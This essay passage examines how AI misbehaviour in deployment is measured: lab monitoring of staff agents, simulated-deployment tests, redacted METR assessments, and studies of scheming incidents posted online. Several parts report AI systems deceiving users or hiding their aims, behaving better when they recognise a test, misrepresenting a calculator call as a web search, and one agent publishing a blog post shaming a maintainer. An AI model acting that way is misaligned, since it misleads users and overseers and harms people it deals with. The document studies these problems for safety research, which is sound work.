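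OpenAI has measured misbehavior in real use, including kinds it also reports in its system cards. It says it analyzed only ChatGPT traffic from users who allow their data to be used. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the main measurements excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and conversations with file attachments. These measurements would exclude an agent like Pell's both because a business builds it on the API and because it works with the business's own files.

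Some evidence from monitoring never reaches the public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a non-public supplement to its February 2026 risk report, with some results of internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had also read five passages missing from the public version. Even with this material, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse. Readers of the public report could have criticized the survey, but could not have known whether the monitoring results made up for its weaknesses.

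The August report also had a public and a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and it added that the speedup was plausibly above two. After reading the private version, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

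### METR's redacted evidence

In METR's fuller study of the same question, an outside team could see a great deal but share little of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had a team inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, ending on October 29, 2026, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyze the data.

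METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says this evidence often had several plausible interpretations, but readers cannot judge the redacted part for themselves. They can follow the published benchmark analysis, but it counted for less in METR's conclusion, and its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analyst's choices.

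The study examined the pace of research and did not depend on reading customers' traces. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Redacting personal data, getting customers' consent or applying differential privacy would not have allowed Anthropic to release this evidence, because it was commercially sensitive. Research on traces can face both privacy and commercial limits, since a trace may contain a customer's private data and also show how a developer's unreleased model works.

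METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent omission because readers know where the gaps are. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

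### A test that mandatory retention blocked

Some research depends on providers not retaining data. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tests AI systems on puzzles designed to measure whether they can learn something new. It keeps part of each puzzle set private because a system that has seen the questions in training could score well without learning anything. Testing a commercial model requires sending these questions to the provider's API, so the foundation requires a zero data retention agreement with every provider it tests.

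Anthropic's 30-day rule for Claude Fable 5 was incompatible with this policy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 the foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model, but said it would post results if it could test it without handing over the questions.

ARC Prize accepts that its questions may leak slowly even under ZDR, so it calls this set "semi-private" and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also monitors the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks, because a narrowing gap can indicate exposure. If the provider kept a copy of the questions, ARC Prize would have to trust the provider's access controls for a month after each test. Even if Anthropic had never looked at the questions, ARC Prize could not have proved this to anyone who doubted a high score.

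The refusal deprived outsiders of reasoning traces as well as a score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models to see how they approached unfamiliar environments. This is one of the few ways outsiders can read an advanced model's traces without handling anyone's personal data. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for its successor on September 3. Evaluators could measure that jump on questions they trusted, but in June they had no comparable result for Fable 5.

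Anthropic introduced the rule to detect cyberattacks and espionage, and solving ARC Prize's puzzles involves neither. The rule applied to ARC Prize because it covered all use of the model. Exempting vetted testers would have reduced monitoring very little.

### Monitoring a lab's own staff

Researchers who cannot read customers' traces can look for substitutes. The most complete substitute is traces from a lab's own engineers, which are available only to the lab. These engineers use the lab's agents all day, often before the public does, and the lab can store and scan their traces without asking customers for permission.

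OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. In five months, the monitoring covered tens of millions of traces, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is meant for rare and serious behavior such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims and hides them.

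If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the rule of three puts the rate of such behavior below about 1 in 7 million, a far tighter bound than shared or donated sessions could give. But the bound holds only if the monitor would recognize scheming, which a model that schemes well would try to hide.

As evidence, OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others. This is encouraging but limited. If employees had reported 20 cases, catching all 20 would still be consistent with missing one in seven. The reports also include only problems that a person noticed, so they can't be used to measure how well the monitor catches problems that nobody noticed.

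The bigger weakness is that OpenAI's engineers are not typical users. They know how agents fail, and they mostly write code, which they can often test. No employee in the sample has to settle a dispute with a motor supplier from an inbox full of other people's letters. Internal monitoring is therefore good evidence about what a model does inside the lab, which is an important risk in itself, but weak evidence about what it does in offices like Aldgate's.

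### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used real conversations to test a new model before its release. They took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The share of bad replies served as a forecast of misbehavior after release, which OpenAI could then compare with real use.

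Models can often recognize a test and may behave better in one. The method's simulated conversations are harder to recognize than invented tests. When asked directly, a model classified at least 98.9% of traditional test runs as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some misbehavior changed by at least half, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older tests. For GPT-5.4, though, it did no better than assuming every rate would stay the same. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking," in which a model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences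 between the simulated and real environments. However, an automated audit of simulated replies from GPT-5.1 would have found calculator hacking, which was then a new kind of misbehavior, before that model's release.

Agents are harder to simulate because an agent's next step depends on files and services that have since changed. To address this, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees and had a language model imitate the tools. When the simulator had no help, a second model asked to pick the real run chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That figure rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it had stood, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A figure of 50% would mean that the second model could not tell the runs apart.

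To replay Pell's errand equally well, OpenAI would need Aldgate's mailbox, contract folder and customer table as they were on that day. The more realistic the simulation, the more of the customer's private data it requires, including documents that the original agent never opened.

Researchers are also likely to miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. Finding no such failures in a million conversations would rule out only rates above 3 in a million, which is 30 times the rate in the example.

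Outsiders can run a weaker version on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Estimates based on WildChat differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. Anyone can use WildChat to compare models from different developers without a company's permission. But its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody has shown that a similar public collection would work for agents.

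### Failures that users post in public

Some users publish screenshots when an agent misbehaves, and researchers can use these posts as evidence without the cooperation of an AI company. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched X for posts between October 2025 and March 2026 that mentioned AI together with deception or alarm and included an image or a link to a shared chat.

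Shaffer Shane and colleagues' search returned almost 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 on how good the evidence was. After merging duplicates, they had 698 incidents with a score of at least 5, which they called "scheming-related." This category includes agents that openly act against their users' wishes as well as agents that conceal what they are doing. None of the incidents scored 9, and 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behavior or some doubt about credibility.

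The only incident to score 8 involved a coding agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. Its owner later shared the agent's instructions, which had not called for this. Public posts are most valuable in cases like this, because they can show that a behavior happens outside the laboratory and can reveal failures for which no provider has a category.

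Incidents found through posts are much less reliable for measuring trends. The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, or 4.9 times, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7 times. This suggests that the increase did not come only from more talk about scheming. But neither figure accounts for the number of agent sessions. If people ran four times as many sessions by the end of the period, the rate of incidents per session would have risen by less than a quarter.

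Evidence about agents is especially hard to authenticate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider links to shared chats impossible to fake, but agents often run outside a chat window, so the evidence tends to be screenshots, which people can doctor. The researchers told their scoring model to be skeptical and to prefer ordinary explanations. On 52 test posts, its scores agreed with human experts' scores about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.77 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). The scoring is therefore fairly trustworthy, but it cannot establish whether a convincing screenshot is real.

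The privacy risk is low, since the users chose to publish and the researchers removed usernames before reviewing the posts, but a screenshot may still show a colleague's name or a customer's file. The posts are also a far more biased sample than most volunteered data, because people post what they notice and what is dramatic or funny. Pell noticed nothing, and even if she had, Aldgate would probably not have let her post the customer list on X.

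METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is smaller and more selective. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, and scores each for how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it concealed. In 25 cases, the agent did both to some degree. The list helps researchers design tests, but like the posts on X, it cannot show how often such incidents occur.

### Supervised access in secure rooms

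National statistical offices have long let researchers study confidential records without taking copies. Researchers work on the office's own computers, sometimes in a locked room, and staff check every table before releasing it. An AI provider could do the same with traces. Its staff would log each file a researcher opened, block copying, and let the researcher take away only findings.

The nearest equivalent in AI is the access that developers have given METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that agents used inside these companies might act against them. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Eight months later, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the study of research speed. Supervised access can produce a fairly open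 report or a mostly closed one, depending on what the company considers a trade secret.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their verdicts. She gives several reasons. Competing companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. Independent scientists have less to gain from moving fast than company staff do. And if an evaluator publishes only a judgment, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. She accepts that redactions and limited staff make full openness impossible. For example, METR's August report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face described its methods but omitted its prompts and code.

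Reading traces in secure rooms is also slow. At five minutes per trace, which is optimistic for a long run, a team the size of METR's could read about 12,000 traces in 11 weeks. But if the team drew those traces at random from the 400,000 unread sessions and found no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate there below 0.025%. This would provide evidence for the same limit that we otherwise get by assuming unread sessions fail at most five times as often as read ones.

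The random sample would be hard to get. If the provider has discarded the sessions, researchers would have nothing to read in a locked room at its office. Customers would have to save a random selection of sessions and admit the researchers themselves, and a bank or hospital with an embarrassing record would have the most reason to refuse. The researchers would also need a lawful basis for reading about people who never used the agent, and confining the work to a locked room does not provide one.

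### The harm that more access can do

A privacy advocate could object to treating unread traces as a problem, because leaving them unread protects the people in them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that an attacker can steal any data on a server and a court can demand it. It adds that neither company has addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs held on a customer's servers. Each new copy adds to the risk. If each store of traces has a 1% chance of a breach each year, and breaches are independent, ten stores have nearly a 10% chance of at least one breach in a year.

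Access granted for one purpose also tends to serve others. A provider that keeps traces to catch attackers decides what counts as unsafe, and can change that definition after the customer has signed. People who expect strangers to read their work may move it elsewhere. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the June rule. If some of them ran an open-weight model on their own machines instead, those who wrote the rule could see less as a result.

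Safety researchers can answer that the failures also harm privacy. Pell's agent sent 212 people's details to a stranger, and if nobody finds out why, it will happen again. At a rate of one case in 200,000 sessions, with 212 people exposed each time, the mistake would expose about 1,060 people per million sessions.

But reading traces at random is a poor way to find this mistake. A team that read 12,000 traces with ten people in each would see the details of up to 120,000 people, more than a hundred times as many as the mistake exposes in a million sessions. It would have only about a 6% chance of finding a single case of the mistake. A reviewer bound to secrecy is less dangerous than a stranger with a customer list, and removing tables and service notes beforehand would reduce the exposure further. Even so, a random sample is justified mainly for measuring how often agents fail overall. To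 find out why one agent wrote to the wrong Marsh, an investigator would do far better to wait until Paula Marsh complains and then read the trace of that session.
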